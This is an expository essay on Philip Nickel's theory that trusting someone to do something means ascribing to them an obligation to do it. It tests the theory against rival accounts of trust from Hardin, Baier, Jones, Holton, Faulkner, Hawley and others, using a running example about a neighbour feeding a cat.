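# Philip J. Nickel's obligation-ascription theory of trust

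## What is the difference between trusting someone and relying on them?

Philip J. Nickel is a philosopher at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands. In the directory PhilPeople, he describes his work as being on trust, agency and human reliance, particularly in technology and medicine. In *Trust and Obligation-Ascription* (2007), he claimed that anyone who trusts a person to do something ascribes to that person an obligation to do it. He called this the Obligation-Ascription Thesis.

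Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about how trust differs from reliance, and Nickel's thesis is one answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most of them think that trust is reliance plus some extra factor, but they disagree about what that factor is.

You rely on something when you act in a way that will succeed only if it performs as you count on it to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the examples of relying on your chair not to collapse and on the temperature not to drop by twenty degrees. You can rely on something without being certain of it, as long as you plan around it happening. Sometimes you have to do this despite grave doubts because you have no other option.

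You can rely on people without trusting them. Annette Baier gave a still widely used example in *Trust and Antitrust*, the 1986 paper that started much of the modern debate. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them. Baier also noticed that people can keep relying on others after they stop trusting them. After someone has poisoned food on the shelves of the local shop, people may still buy their food there because they have nowhere else to go.

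Nickel's claim is about trusting someone *to do* something. Philosophers call this three-place trust because it involves a person who trusts, a trusted party and a task. In *Trust in Society*, Karen Cook gives the example of someone who might trust you to handle the mail and feed the cat during a vacation, but not with the car or a child. People also speak of simply trusting someone, with no task in mind. A few philosophers think this kind of trust is more basic, since an infant seems to trust its mother without any thought of what it trusts her to do. Nickel doesn't need to settle this dispute, because his thesis covers only trust that involves a task.

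### Expecting that and expecting of

The word "expect" can refer to two attitudes, and much of the argument about trust depends on distinguishing them. A predictive expectation is the belief that someone or something will probably do a certain thing. A normative expectation is the attitude that they ought to do it, whether or not it is likely.

Katherine Dormandy (2020), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on trust and knowledge, illustrates the difference between trusting and relying with an example about washing dishes. A woman has worked late on a night when it is her turn to wash up. Her partner usually does the dishes when she works late, so she expects *that* he will do them, but she doesn't expect it *of* him because it is her turn. On another night it is his turn, but he often forgets, so she expects it of him without expecting that he will do it.

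Kant's neighbours had only the predictive kind, which fits with how little they could have complained about. Where people do trust, Dormandy argues, gratitude is appropriate if the trusted person does what they were trusted to do, and a sense of betrayal is appropriate if they don't. P. F. Strawson used the term "reactive attitudes" for responses to another person's conduct toward us, such as gratitude and resentment. It makes no sense to resent an object, such as a broken chair.

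Nickel thinks trust involves both kinds of expectation. In an interview that Eindhoven University of Technology published in February 2009, he described trust as betting on people and also morally expecting them to do well. Other philosophers have tried to explain trust with only one of these expectations, or with something else, and one small case is enough to test their accounts.

### Mira, Tom and the cat

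Mira is going away for two weeks, and her neighbour Tom has said he will feed her cat. She gives him a key and leaves without booking a cattery. She is relying on Tom, because the cat will go hungry if he doesn't turn up, and she also trusts him.

A woman across the road puts out food for strays every evening. Mira could rely on her too, perhaps with better odds, since the woman never misses a night. But if the woman stopped, Mira would have no grounds to reproach her. What does Mira's attitude to Tom include that her attitude to the woman lacks?

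Russell Hardin, a political theorist, explained trust in terms of the trusted person's interests. InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, reproduces his definition from *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002): I trust you because I think you value our relationship and therefore have reasons of your own to take my interests seriously. Hardin's phrase for this is "you encapsulate my interests in your own interests." Tom has such a reason because he will be living next door to Mira for years and would like her to take in his parcels. Or he may simply be fond of her; Cook points out that encapsulation can also come from caring about someone's welfare. The woman across the road feeds strays for reasons unrelated to Mira, so she does not encapsulate Mira's interests. Hardin can therefore distinguish trust from the reliance of Kant's neighbours.

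He can also explain why Mira should think harder when more is at stake. Nickel and Vaesen (2012), in *Risk and Trust*, describe a family of theories that treat trusting as a kind of bet, in which one weighs the chance of performance against the possible gains and losses. In a toy version, suppose success would benefit Mira by *B*, failure would harm her by *L*, and she thinks the chance that Tom performs is *p*. Leaving the cat with him is better than staying at home when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*L*, that is, when *p* > *L*/(*B* + *L*). If the harm from failure would be four times the benefit from success, she needs *p* above 0.8. If the cat is diabetic and the ratio is nineteen to one, she needs *p* above 0.95. Hardin adds that she should look for evidence about *p* in what Tom stands to lose by damaging their relationship.

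Hardin wanted a concept of trust that helps to explain cooperation, so it would be unfair to judge his account only by how well it fits the way people talk. *The Street-Level Epistemology of Trust* (1992) treats trust as a practical problem for a particular person drawing on their own experience. Bad experience can lower someone's trust and make them miss chances for mutual gain. If Mira's last neighbour forgot the cat, she may pay for a cattery every summer and never find out that Tom would gladly have looked after it.

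But change Tom a little. He is moving to another city next month and doesn't much care whether he ever hears from Mira again. He said he would feed the cat, and he does what he says. It seems that Mira can trust this Tom perfectly well, yet Cook notes that Hardin's definition excludes acts done purely because they are right. (She adds that many apparent cases of this turn out, on a closer look, to involve encapsulated interest after all. Perhaps Tom cares about his reputation. It is not obvious that he must.)

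There is also a problem in the other direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants them around to fantasise about. He takes enough of their interests into account to keep the relationship going, but they would not call him trustworthy if they knew why.

Hardin's account has a larger problem when Tom fails. It implies that Mira only misjudged Tom's interests, but she will feel that *Tom* did something wrong, and the account doesn't support that complaint. Dormandy argues that any norm Tom broke comes from elsewhere, such as the affection between the two, and concludes that Hardin has described mere reliance. That conclusion seems too strong, since Hardin can distinguish Tom from the woman across the road, but his account's failure to support Mira's complaint is still a real problem.

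Baier thought the extra factor was Tom's goodwill toward Mira. As a first approximation, she defined trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will." Tom has a key and could read Mira's letters or let the cat starve, but she leaves for the airport confident that he won't. Baier says we may rely on a shopkeeper's concern for his profits to keep poison off the shelves, and also trust him to want his customers unharmed. We often do both at once, though he can betray us only if we trust him.

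Baier's account is especially good at explaining the parts of an arrangement that nobody spelled out. She thought of trust as leaving something you value in another person's care, which requires that person to use judgement. Suppose the cat stops eating on the fourth day, and Mira left no instructions for this. She trusts Tom to ring her or a vet, and not to just keep filling the bowl. Mira has given him discretionary authority, which is the power to settle questions that fixed rules don't settle. That authority has limits, even for someone who means well. Baier's example is a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it. Tom would similarly exceed his authority if he switched the cat to a vegan diet.

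But relying on someone's goodwill is neither sufficient nor necessary for trust. It isn't sufficient because a swindler can rely on his victim's goodwill without trusting him. Richard Holton raised this case against Baier in 1994, and *Trust and the Trickster Problem*, a 2012 paper by Zac Cogley, built an argument around it, with the fraudster Bernie Madoff as the main example. A thief might tell Tom that he is Mira's brother and has locked himself out. He is relying on Tom's kindness to get the key, but he doesn't trust Tom, and he would have no grounds for feeling betrayed if Tom refused. Goodwill isn't necessary either, because Mira could trust Tom even if he found her irritating but kept his word anyway.

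Cogley repairs the goodwill account by saying that the trusting person must believe the other party *owes* them goodwill, which the thief does not believe about Tom. This makes a normative expectation central to trust, and something like it was needed anyway to explain betrayal. People are free to grow less fond of their neighbours. If Mira had counted only on Tom's fondness, she would be sad to see it fade, but it is hard to see why that would be a betrayal.

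Karen Jones, in a 1996 article that Cogley quotes at length, kept the goodwill requirement and added to it. She defined trust as an attitude of optimism that the other person's goodwill and competence will cover the dealings in question, together with an expectation that knowing they are being counted on will move them "directly and favorably." Competence is needed because Tom's goodwill is not much use if he doesn't know what to feed the cat. (Baier also included a belief in the trusted party's competence in *Trust*, her later lectures.) The new idea is dependence-responsiveness, which means being moved to perform by the knowledge that a particular person is relying on you. If Mira trusts Tom to feed the cat, she expects him to do it partly *because* she is counting on him. That thought has to carry real weight with him, but it needn't outweigh everything else, and Jones would allow for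 a Tom who misses an evening to take his father to hospital.

This accounts for the woman across the road, who has no idea that Mira is counting on her. It also explains why trust can be unwelcome. If Mira has asked three times this year, Tom may start to mind being counted on, even though he doesn't object to her thinking him kind.

Optimism also affects how Mira interprets Tom's behavior. When three days pass without a message, she assumes that he is busy, where a suspicious person would assume the worst. Jones wrote, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that optimism "restricts the inferences we will make about the likely actions of another." Her cautionary example is Othello, who can't see that Iago is deceiving him. Cogley replies that an ordinary belief can bias people just as well, and that Jones's account counts people as trusting when they merely hope. If Mira has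 serious doubts about Tom but leaves the cat with him because the catteries are full, she is gambling, not trusting him. Cogley is right that hope isn't trust, but this is less clearly a problem for Jones, since someone who hopes Tom will feed the cat but expects him not to is hardly optimistic.

Jones herself dropped goodwill from her account for a different reason. If goodwill means friendly feeling, trust often exists without it, and if it covers every decent motive, it becomes, in her words, a "meaningless catchall." A later paper, *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, describes trustworthiness as competence together with direct responsiveness to the fact that someone is counting on you.

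With or without goodwill, the account does not explain Mira's complaint. Jones's 1996 definition, as worded, concerns what *will* move Tom, which looks like a prediction about his psychology, although Dormandy lists Jones among those who build trust from normative expectations alone. If Mira's reliance does not move him, the prediction was false, but that does not explain why he should apologise.

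Holton started from the complaint, and on his view trusting Tom means relying on him while being disposed to have reactive attitudes toward him. Mira is ready to feel betrayed if he fails, and perhaps grateful if he doesn't. Cogley describes this as reliance from the "participant stance", the outlook in which we deal with others as people we might resent or thank. Tom doesn't need a particular motive, so Mira can trust him even if he is moving away or finds her irritating. She can also decide to trust him while still somewhat unsure that he will come through, as people do seem to do.

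Holton also used the stance to answer the case of the swindler, who usually doesn't feel betrayed by a refusal and just moves on to someone else. Cogley doubts that this answer works. One difficulty is that an easily offended thief might feel betrayed when Tom won't hand over the key. He would then meet Holton's condition, even though his indignation would be absurd.

Readiness to feel betrayed is a good sign of trust, but it can't be what makes a failure a betrayal. Collin O'Neil argues in *Betraying Trust* that trust can itself be betrayed, and that describing the trusting person's attitude doesn't explain how. Suppose Mira comes home to a starving cat and is too jet-lagged to feel anything. Tom has still let her down. If she comes home furious with the woman across the road for skipping a night, her fury doesn't make the woman's night off a betrayal. O'Neil tries to explain the difference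 by an obligation that trust can create. Nickel's 2007 proposal was about Mira's attitude. It holds that in trusting Tom, she already regards him as obligated to feed the cat, and so as open to blame if he doesn't.

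## What does it mean to say that trust ascribes an obligation?

Nickel's thesis in *Trust and Obligation-Ascription* is that if you trust someone to do something, you ascribe to them an obligation to do it. So if Mira thinks of the feeding as a favour Tom could drop whenever he liked, she doesn't trust him to do it, even if she is sure he will.

Someone can ascribe an obligation to a person without trusting that person to meet it. Suppose Tom has promised to feed Mira's cat while she is on holiday, but forgot on two earlier holidays. Mira may be certain that he is obligated to do it this time and still book a cattery. People often ascribe obligations to those they distrust, as a lender does when he sends a debt collector. The thesis therefore gives a necessary condition for trust, not a definition. A willingness to rely on the person is an obvious candidate for what else trust requires. Nickel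 and Vaesen start from a deliberately neutral definition of trust as a disposition to rely willingly on someone to act in ways that benefit or protect you. They exclude reliance that comes only from coercion or a lack of alternatives.

### Requirement and blame

Nickel explains obligation-ascription through two ideas, requirement and the appropriateness of blame. Requirement separates an obligation from other things Mira might like Tom to do. It would be kind of him to water the tomatoes while he is there, and she may think it a bit lazy not to, but she doesn't think he *has* to.

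Blame is needed to identify the relevant kind of obligation because people also use "ought" and "supposed to" where nobody would be at fault. Nickel (2011), in *Trust in Technological Systems*, points out that I can say I ought to have remembered something without supposing that I had a moral obligation to remember it. Likewise, Mira might say that a healthy cat ought to finish its bowl, but she wouldn't blame the cat for leaving food. When she says that Tom ought to fill the bowl, she means that he would be open to blame if he didn't, at least if he had no good excuse. Blame could be appropriate even if she is too tired or too forgiving to blame him.

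The thesis concerns what Mira ascribes to Tom, so Tom need not have the obligation. Suppose she never asked him, but texts from the airport that the key is under the mat and that she trusts him with the cat. Tom could fairly reply that he agreed to nothing. Mira still regards him as obligated, and her attitude can be trust even though it is presumptuous. In the same 2011 paper, Nickel makes the general point by noting that philosophers who think nobody has free will may conclude that blame is never legitimate, but not that it doesn't exist.

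Nickel's thesis, as he worded it, does not require the trusted person to have a moral motive. Tom might feed the cat every evening only because he hopes to run into the woman across the road, and Mira could still have been right to think that he had to feed it. Nickel (2017) makes this explicit in *Being Pragmatic about Trust*, where he favours the view that the trusting person applies a norm to the trusted party, who need not be responding to that same norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, groups Nickel with philosophers who think a trustworthy person must have a particular kind of motive, in his case moral obligation, and reports the worry that such theories moralise trust by demanding a moral motive.

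### The attitude and the reasons for it

Nickel holds that even if trust is a moral attitude, people don't need moral reasons to trust. He distinguishes the attitude of trust from its ground, the reason someone trusts. Mira's attitude includes the thought that Tom must feed the cat. Her ground might be that he is a decent man, or that he wants her to take in his parcels.

Many of the grounds for trust that Nickel and Vaesen list have little to do with anyone's character. The trusted party may want to deal with you again or protect a reputation, or may work in an institution that enforces good behavior. In one of their examples, a client hires a dredging company for a small job. The client doesn't work out the environmental risks. Instead, the client counts on the company to use suitable methods and obey the law because regulators exist and the company has a reputation to protect. Those reasons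 are commercial, but the client can still think the company is obligated to dredge safely.

A ground can also be purely predictive. Suppose Tom has fed the cat on 95 of the last 100 evenings when Mira was away, and the woman across the road has put out food for strays on 95 of the last 100 evenings. Mira has the same evidence about both and is equally confident that each will do it again, but she trusts only Tom because she thinks only he is obligated to.

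So prediction can support the attitude but can't replace it. In *Being Pragmatic about Trust*, Nickel describes a game in which Francesca can give George $20. George will use it to earn $80, and he alone decides whether she gets any of it back. Francesca hands over the money because she guesses that George thinks she is his enemy and likes to keep his enemies close. Nickel says that most philosophers would not call this trust, and he lists his own account among those that exclude it. The distinction between attitude and ground helps to explain why. Francesca's cynical reason doesn't disqualify her, because if she acted on the same guess but also thought that George was obligated to give her a share, she would satisfy the Obligation-Ascription Thesis.

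### Can amoral people trust each other?

Nickel goes further and says that the thesis is compatible with trust among amoral people on amoral grounds. Two burglars, for example, might agree to split their takings. Neither cares about right and wrong, but each expects the other to pay for fear of retaliation, which is an amoral ground. Under the thesis, each burglar must also regard the other as obligated to pay, and it isn't obvious that someone without moral concern can do that.

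Whether amoral people are a problem for Nickel's theory depends on how amoral they are. A burglar who ignores his own duties but is outraged when someone cheats him is no problem, and such people are not rare. The harder case is a burglar who is indifferent to morality altogether. He knows how other people use the word "obligation" and could correctly say that his partner has one, much as an atheist can correctly say what counts as a sin. That looks more like reporting other people's standards than holding his partner to a standard. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can sincerely judge that an act is morally required and yet be completely unmoved. If nobody can, this burglar isn't really ascribing an obligation.

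Perhaps the burglars have a code. They think you shouldn't cheat a partner, and they would blame anyone who did, though they care nothing for the people they rob. Their trust then includes both the requirement and the blame that Nickel describes. It is less clear that their attitude is *moral*, which is what he set out to defend, unless a code among thieves counts as a small piece of morality, as it probably does.

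The trusted party can't be completely amoral either. Nickel and Vaesen say that people we trust must be responsive enough to moral requirements and to the expectations of the situation to be suitable objects of moral attitudes. A burglar who knew that his partner was unresponsive to all such requirements and expectations could still predict what the partner would do out of fear, but it would make little sense to hold the partner to an obligation. Nickel's claim about amoral trust is plausible for people who have little moral concern, but much less plausible for people who have no grasp of being answerable to anyone.

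### How can an ascribed obligation move anyone to act?

Nickel also defends the thesis against what he calls a challenge of motivational inefficacy. A theory of trust ought to help explain why people cooperate, but Tom can't see Mira's thought that he is obligated. If they have an agreement and both know about it, his action is easy to explain, because he knows what he said he would do and that she is counting on it. But much trust involves no such agreement, and in those cases the obligation she ascribes to him can seem not to help explain why he acts.

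Nickel argued in 2007 that obligation-ascription can motivate people even without definite, mutually known agreements. *Trust and Testimony* (Nickel 2012) restates the idea and gives traffic rules as an example. A pedestrian who steps onto a crossing when the lights change thinks that drivers have to stop at a red light, and she expects them to take the rule seriously. A driver stops because he also thinks he has to. He needn't know that she is relying on him, or even have noticed her. They reason separately from the same requirement, and their actions fit together.

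Nickel and Vaesen take a similar example from the sociologist Eric Uslaner, in which the owner of a fruit stand leaves it unattended and expects passing strangers to pay for what they take. Nobody has negotiated an agreement, but the owner thinks that people who take fruit must pay for it, and most people who stop there think so too.

This answer is good but incomplete, because the pedestrian's ascription of an obligation affects only her own behavior. The driver stops because he respects the rule, and he would have stopped even if she had trusted nobody. So the answer depends on both of them already accepting the same requirement, and on that requirement influencing the driver at the time. Nickel and Vaesen cite research showing that people's readiness to do the right thing by a stranger varies a great deal with conditions such as time pressure, so the pedestrian probably shouldn't rely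 on the rule alone.

Nickel mentions another way for an ascribed obligation to have an effect in 2017. He says that ascribing norms to people and holding them to those norms is a fundamental way in which humans change the balance of each other's reasons. When Mira says to Tom on the stairs, "You won't forget, will you?", she gives him a reason he may not have had before, because he now knows he would have to face her if he forgot. This explains how her attitude can affect his conduct, but only when she lets him know about it, so it doesn't explain the case of the driver who never saw the pedestrian.

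Neither reply helps much with the thoroughly indifferent burglars, who have no regard for the requirement and wouldn't be moved by a reproach. If they cooperate, they do so out of fear. Nickel can accept this, since he claims only that obligation-ascription *can* motivate people, but it means that in the most amoral cases the ground of trust explains the cooperation and the ascribed obligation adds very little to the explanation.

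### Why not start from resentment?

Holton, who explained trust as reliance plus a readiness for reactive attitudes such as resentment, would agree with Nickel about most ordinary cases. Nickel ended his 2007 paper by briefly arguing that a moral account like his has advantages over one based on such attitudes. His later work suggests that the main advantage is that an ascribed obligation explains why resentment would be appropriate.

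Holton's best-known example is a class exercise in which a student lets himself fall and relies on his classmates to catch him. We can tell that he trusts them because he would feel betrayed if they let him drop. Nickel replies in *Trust and Testimony* that the student may simply think that people should catch someone who is falling. Ascribing that obligation to his classmates gives him a reason to resent them if they step aside. If he thought they were free to step aside, it is hard to see what he would resent.

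A prediction can't supply that reason. In *Trust in Technological Systems*, Nickel argues that when something likely fails to happen, this doesn't contradict the judgement that it was likely. He was writing about people who get angry at cars that won't start, but the argument also applies to Tom. If Mira thought there was a 95 per cent chance that he would feed the cat, and he didn't, then something with a one-in-twenty chance has happened. She might be puzzled, or lower her estimate for next year. Her anger at Tom makes sense only if she also thought he was supposed to feed the cat.

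Trust may also exist without readiness to feel betrayed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the 2007 paper in connection with "therapeutic trust", as when parents lend a teenager the car, half expecting trouble, in the hope of teaching her responsibility. These parents can think their daughter is obligated to bring the car back undamaged, yet not feel betrayed by a dent they anticipated. If they do trust her, an account that requires readiness to feel betrayed is too narrow, while the Obligation-Ascription Thesis still fits.

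Hinchman (2017), in *On the Risks of Resting Assured*, cites the sixth section of Nickel's paper among works that reject both the emphasis on betrayal and the "moralizing" of trust. The example of the parents fits with rejecting the emphasis on betrayal. But rejecting the "moralizing" of trust is hard to reconcile with Nickel's introduction of the paper as a defence of the view that trust is a moral attitude.

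### Mira and Tom again

Nickel's theory covers the case in which Tom is about to move away but keeps his word anyway, which Hardin's definition left out. For Nickel, an interest in keeping up the relationship is just one possible ground for trust. He and Hardin also disagree about the opposite case. Suppose Tom does value the relationship and has got into the habit of looking in on the cat when Mira is away for a night. She counts on this but thinks he is free to stop at any time. Hardin can call this trust, but Nickel can't. Nickel's verdict is harder to accept here, since many people would say that Mira trusts Tom to look in.

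If Tom finds Mira irritating, that is a problem for Baier's account but not for Nickel's, because people can have obligations to neighbours they dislike. Baier's account does better when the cat stops eating and Mira has left no instructions. Under Nickel's thesis, Mira ascribes to Tom an obligation to do X, but she never had ringing the vet in mind, so X has to be something broad, such as looking after the cat sensibly. Whether Tom deserves blame then depends on how well he used his discretionary authority. Nickel can say this, but Baier had already made judging how people use such authority central to trust.

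Nickel requires neither the optimism nor the dependence-responsiveness of Jones's early account. Mira can trust Tom to feed the cat even if he does it because he said he would, and would do the same for anyone. Nickel compares optimism to a wind that blows people toward relying on each other. Optimism helps explain why people sometimes rely on others more than the evidence warrants, but they also have reasons to rely "even when the wind is still." Even if Mira were gloomy, she could have a good reason to hand Tom the key.

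Holton and Nickel disagree about cases in which a person's feelings don't match their judgements. Suppose Mira has trained herself not to feel resentment or gratitude. She leaves Tom the key, believes that he has to feed the cat, and would calmly conclude that he had done wrong if he didn't. She fails Holton's test for trust but meets Nickel's condition. The easily offended thief passes Holton's test, but on Nickel's view he doesn't trust Tom, because he knows that Tom owes him nothing and so doesn't ascribe an obligation to him.

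## Does trust always involve ascribing an obligation?

The Obligation-Ascription Thesis doesn't require dependence-responsiveness, but the philosopher Paul Faulkner considers it central to trust. *On Telling and Trusting* (2007) distinguishes predictive trust, which is only confidence that someone will do something, from affective trust. If Mira trusts Tom affectively, she expects him to know that she depends on him and to be moved by it, and she would resent him if he weren't.

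Dependence-responsiveness helps explain why betrayal is personal. In an example from Nickel, Britta names Leif as a reference on a job application. Leif lets her keep thinking he will support her, then deliberately fails to. He has exploited her reliance on him, which seems worse than neglecting a general duty to write references.

Faulkner also used the idea to explain why we believe what people tell us. A speaker who knows that you are relying on her, and cares about that, will take more trouble to tell you the truth. So you have a reason to believe her, which an eavesdropper lacks because the speaker can't adjust what she says to a listener she doesn't know about.

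### Trust without a personal bond

Nickel replied in *Trust and Testimony* with cases in which people seem to trust without expecting dependence-responsiveness. In one case, Professor Zorn writes long, helpful comments on her students' essays, although almost none of the students read them and everybody knows it. Sam has never spoken to her, but he thinks professors should write such comments and expects her to. He knows that Zorn has little reason to think he will read hers. If his essay came back with no comments, he would resent it and drop her class.

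Another case concerns True Travelers, a forum where hotel owners advertise. News reports have exposed so many unreliable posts that most users disbelieve every post, and the owners know this. A few owners take care to post accurate information anyway. Chung hears from friends that the owner of Hotel Stranieri is honest, so he believes the owner's posts that internet access is free and that his stay will cost €68. If the posts are false, he will resent the owner and warn his friends.

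It would be irrational for Sam or Chung to think that the other person performs because of his reliance, since neither Zorn nor the owner expects that reliance. Yet both men are willing to rely on someone and ready to resent a failure. Faulkner treated that readiness as a sign of affective trust, so Nickel is applying Faulkner's own test to argue against him.

His remaining case is a prisoner's dilemma without communication. In a toy version, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, but a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Suppose one player cooperates anyway, relying on the other to do the same. She can't expect him to respond to her reliance, because he doesn't know whether she is relying on him. But if the stakes are high, she may think he has a responsibility to cooperate, and resent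 him if he defects. Nickel offers this only as a description of a motive someone might have, not as a solution to the dilemma.

The hotel is the most convincing of the three cases. Sam arguably holds Zorn to a professional standard and predicts that she will meet it, but this will look like trust mainly to people who already agree with Nickel. Chung is staking money on a stranger's honesty, and most people would say that he trusts the owner. A defender of Faulkner might answer that the owner writes for whichever few readers do believe the posts. But then the owner is responding to somebody's reliance, not to Chung's in particular. Nickel points out that weakening the condition in this way would undo Faulkner's argument about testimony, because an eavesdropper can also expect a speaker to know that somebody is relying on her.

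Nickel explains the personal side of betrayal without appealing to trust. If a neighbour steals your bicycle, you have a complaint that bystanders lack, even if you never trusted him, because you were his target. Britta likewise has a complaint against Leif because she was his target. This seems right about who may complain, but it doesn't explain why Leif's conduct would hurt her more than a theft would.

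Nickel also thinks that a normative expectation can give a hearer a reason to believe a speaker. Trusting a speaker involves a normative expectation that she will tell the truth. That expectation makes sense only if she is responsive to a strong reason to be truthful, such as an obligation. Someone responsive to such a reason is more likely to tell the truth, other things being equal. So a hearer whose trust is warranted has an extra reason to believe her, and so does an eavesdropper. However, the argument needs more than the Obligation-Ascription Thesis, because the reason to believe the speaker comes mostly from whatever warrants the hearer's trust. Mira can think that Tom ought to tell her the truth while doubting that he cares, and then the obligation gives her no reason to believe him.

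### How does cooperation begin?

If trust always required an ascribed obligation, it might be too rare to explain much about how people come to cooperate. Nickel develops Hardin's interest in explaining cooperation into what he calls the Explanatory Constraint. Under this constraint, trust should result from the central concerns or interests of the people involved and should help explain how cooperative practices and institutions arise and survive.

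This favours broad concepts of trust. The sociologist James Coleman counted as trust any disposition to rely on another person to satisfy a substantial need, provided the expected gains justify the possible losses. On his view, Francesca trusts George in their $20 game, which researchers call the Trust Game, even if she takes a cynical view of his motive. They may go on dealing with each other if George shares the money, or she may insist on rules or penalties next time if he keeps it. Her reliance helps to explain either outcome, whether or not she thought well of him.

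Nickel's historical example is the nineteenth-century historian Francis Parkman's account of a meeting between the French explorer La Salle and the Illinois people. La Salle's eight canoes drifted in line into a settlement of about eighty wigwams, and his men stepped ashore with guns in hand. Two chiefs came forward holding out a calumet, a ceremonial pipe that signalled peace, while another restrained young warriors who were aiming arrows from the far bank. La Salle held up his own calumet, and soon the Illinois were feeding the French by hand.

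Did they trust each other? Nickel poses a dilemma for philosophers who restrict trust to special attitudes, and he includes moral expectations among those attitudes. If the two sides did not trust each other, trust doesn't help to explain how their cooperation began. If they did, they must have had attitudes that Parkman doesn't mention and that they had too little evidence to justify. (Parkman was writing some two centuries later, so he is a poor witness to what the Illinois expected.)

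Nickel thinks that some restricted accounts can explain trust without ascribing an obligation. Some psychologists distinguish confidence, which rests on solid information about how someone will behave, from trust, which takes over where that information runs out. An account can therefore be useful if it captures this difference, doesn't restrict motives too much, and identifies a way in which trust produces cooperation. Dependence-responsiveness does well by these criteria, because openly relying on someone may make them more reliable than they would otherwise have been. Each side used a pipe to invite that kind of reliance.

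But Nickel says this works only on a broad reading, which includes people who respond to reliance because they fear sanctions, want to protect a reputation, or have a cunning motive like George's. Faulkner is unlikely to accept that reading, because he holds that a trustworthy person treats the other's dependence as a reason to perform and acts for that reason.

Nickel defends his own view on similar grounds. When someone falls short of a norm that others hold them to, people sometimes set up sanctions or institutions to get better compliance. An ascribed obligation can therefore help explain a new institution even when the trusted party ignores the obligation. He concedes that the Explanatory Constraint may favour an account that ties trust closely to dependence-responsiveness, read broadly. But he maintains his earlier objection that trust doesn't *require* dependence-responsiveness, and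 he treats the constraint as one consideration among several. No group of experts has the authority to settle what "trust" means in the way that doctors may settle what "arthritis" means.

How badly the meeting with La Salle damages the Obligation-Ascription Thesis depends on what the Illinois were thinking. If the French had opened fire during the meal, the Illinois would surely have thought that their guests had wronged them, so by then they were plausibly ascribing an obligation. The earlier moment, when two chiefs walked toward armed strangers who might not even have recognised the pipe, is harder for the thesis to explain. Perhaps the chiefs thought that nobody should shoot a person who comes in peace, or perhaps they judged that walking out was safer than fighting. The thesis allows trust only in the first case, but the history of the cooperation would be the same in both.

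In the doctoral dissertation *The Conditions of Trust*, Pope (2024) uses the constraint to argue against every account that gives trust a necessary condition, explicitly including Nickel's. Pope's example is Paula, who asks a stranger for directions in an unfamiliar city and is disposed to rely on the answer, though she knows nothing about the stranger's reliability or goodwill. This case poses little difficulty for Nickel, because even if the stranger isn't obligated to stop and help, Paula can easily think that anyone who does give directions is obligated not to make them up.

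Two of Pope's other examples are more difficult for the theory. Farming neighbours may come to rely on each other simply because they have seen that it benefits them, and infants seem to trust their mothers long before they could ascribe anything. Pope reports Nickel's answer that a trusting person needn't be aware of the obligation-ascription or able to state it, as long as they behave in ways that treat the act as required and failure as open to blame. This is a good answer for adults who have never thought about the matter, but it is less convincing for newborns. Nickel himself cites evidence that children learn to tell accidental failures from purposeful ones in their second or third year, and it is hard to see how a child could blame anyone before then. So the thesis probably excludes the earliest infant trust, which Baier considered the seed of all later trust.

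### Obligation, commitment and "ought"

Katherine Hawley agreed that trust has a normative element but didn't think it was obligation. On her 2014 account, Mira trusts Tom to feed the cat if she believes he has a commitment to feed it and relies on him to meet that commitment. If she believes he has the commitment but doesn't rely on him to meet it, she distrusts him. For Hawley, commitments can be implicit, trivial or unwelcome, and they can come with a role.

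Hawley argues against obligation with an example set in the Wild West. Two armed strangers meet in a desert where everyone knows there are no rules. Each has an obligation not to kill the other, but neither has made any commitment, explicit or implicit. She thought neither trust nor distrust would be appropriate between them.

Tallant (2022), in *Trusting What Ought to Happen*, replies that whether someone trusts is a separate question from whether that trust is appropriate. If one stranger lowers his gun because he believes the other ought not to shoot, he may well be trusting, even if unwisely. Nickel could say the same. He could also reply more simply that his thesis gives only a necessary condition for trust, so someone who ascribes an obligation without trusting is not a counterexample. Pope objects that you can rely on a doctor, and think she is obligated to tell the truth, without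 trusting her. Nickel's thesis allows this for the same reason.

A case that Tallant uses against Hawley supports Nickel's theory. Alice, a detective, learns that a blackmailer has made Smith agree to rob a shop. She plans a sting and relies on Smith to go through with the robbery, but he refuses at the last minute. Hawley's account implies that Alice trusted Smith in the full, moral sense, because she believed he had a commitment and relied on him to meet it. That seems wrong. Nickel can deny that she trusted him in this sense, since she never thought he was obligated to rob the shop.

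Tallant doesn't discuss Nickel, but he starts with a similar account. He first defines trusting someone to do something as believing that they ought to do it and relying on them to do it. He then drops the reliance condition, because Hilary can trust an online shop to deliver by Christmas and still buy from a local one. Nor are the two original conditions enough for trust. Elizabeth, who has ordered food for an important dinner, learns too late that the caterers are hopeless. She still relies on them and thinks they ought to deliver, but she no longer trusts them to. In Tallant's final version, the trusting person believes that the other ought to do the thing and *would* do it if called upon.

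Nickel would find that second belief too strong. Pope describes a case from the 2007 paper in which a businessperson lets a novice assistant manage a minor account, expecting him to lose the account, because the experience will do him good. Nickel counts this as trust, but Tallant can't count it as trust.

Tallant also uses "ought" more widely than Nickel uses "obligation", to cover both a promise that Tom ought to keep and a well-made ladder that ought to hold your weight. He accepts both moral and predictive trust. This lets him take ordinary talk about trusting ladders literally, but it also means that Kant's neighbours trust Kant in the predictive sense. Nickel does not count them as trusting Kant, because he requires that blame be appropriate.

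Simion and Willard-Kyle (2023), in *Trust, trustworthiness, and obligation*, focus on the trusted party. They define someone's trustworthiness to do a thing as the strength of their disposition to fulfil their obligations to do it. In their example, George and Ann usually do the dishes when they are supposed to, though both may neglect them during the Eurovision final. George will also neglect them to finish a book, so Ann is more trustworthy about dishes. The obligations needn't be moral, so a professional thief can be trustworthy about his contracts.

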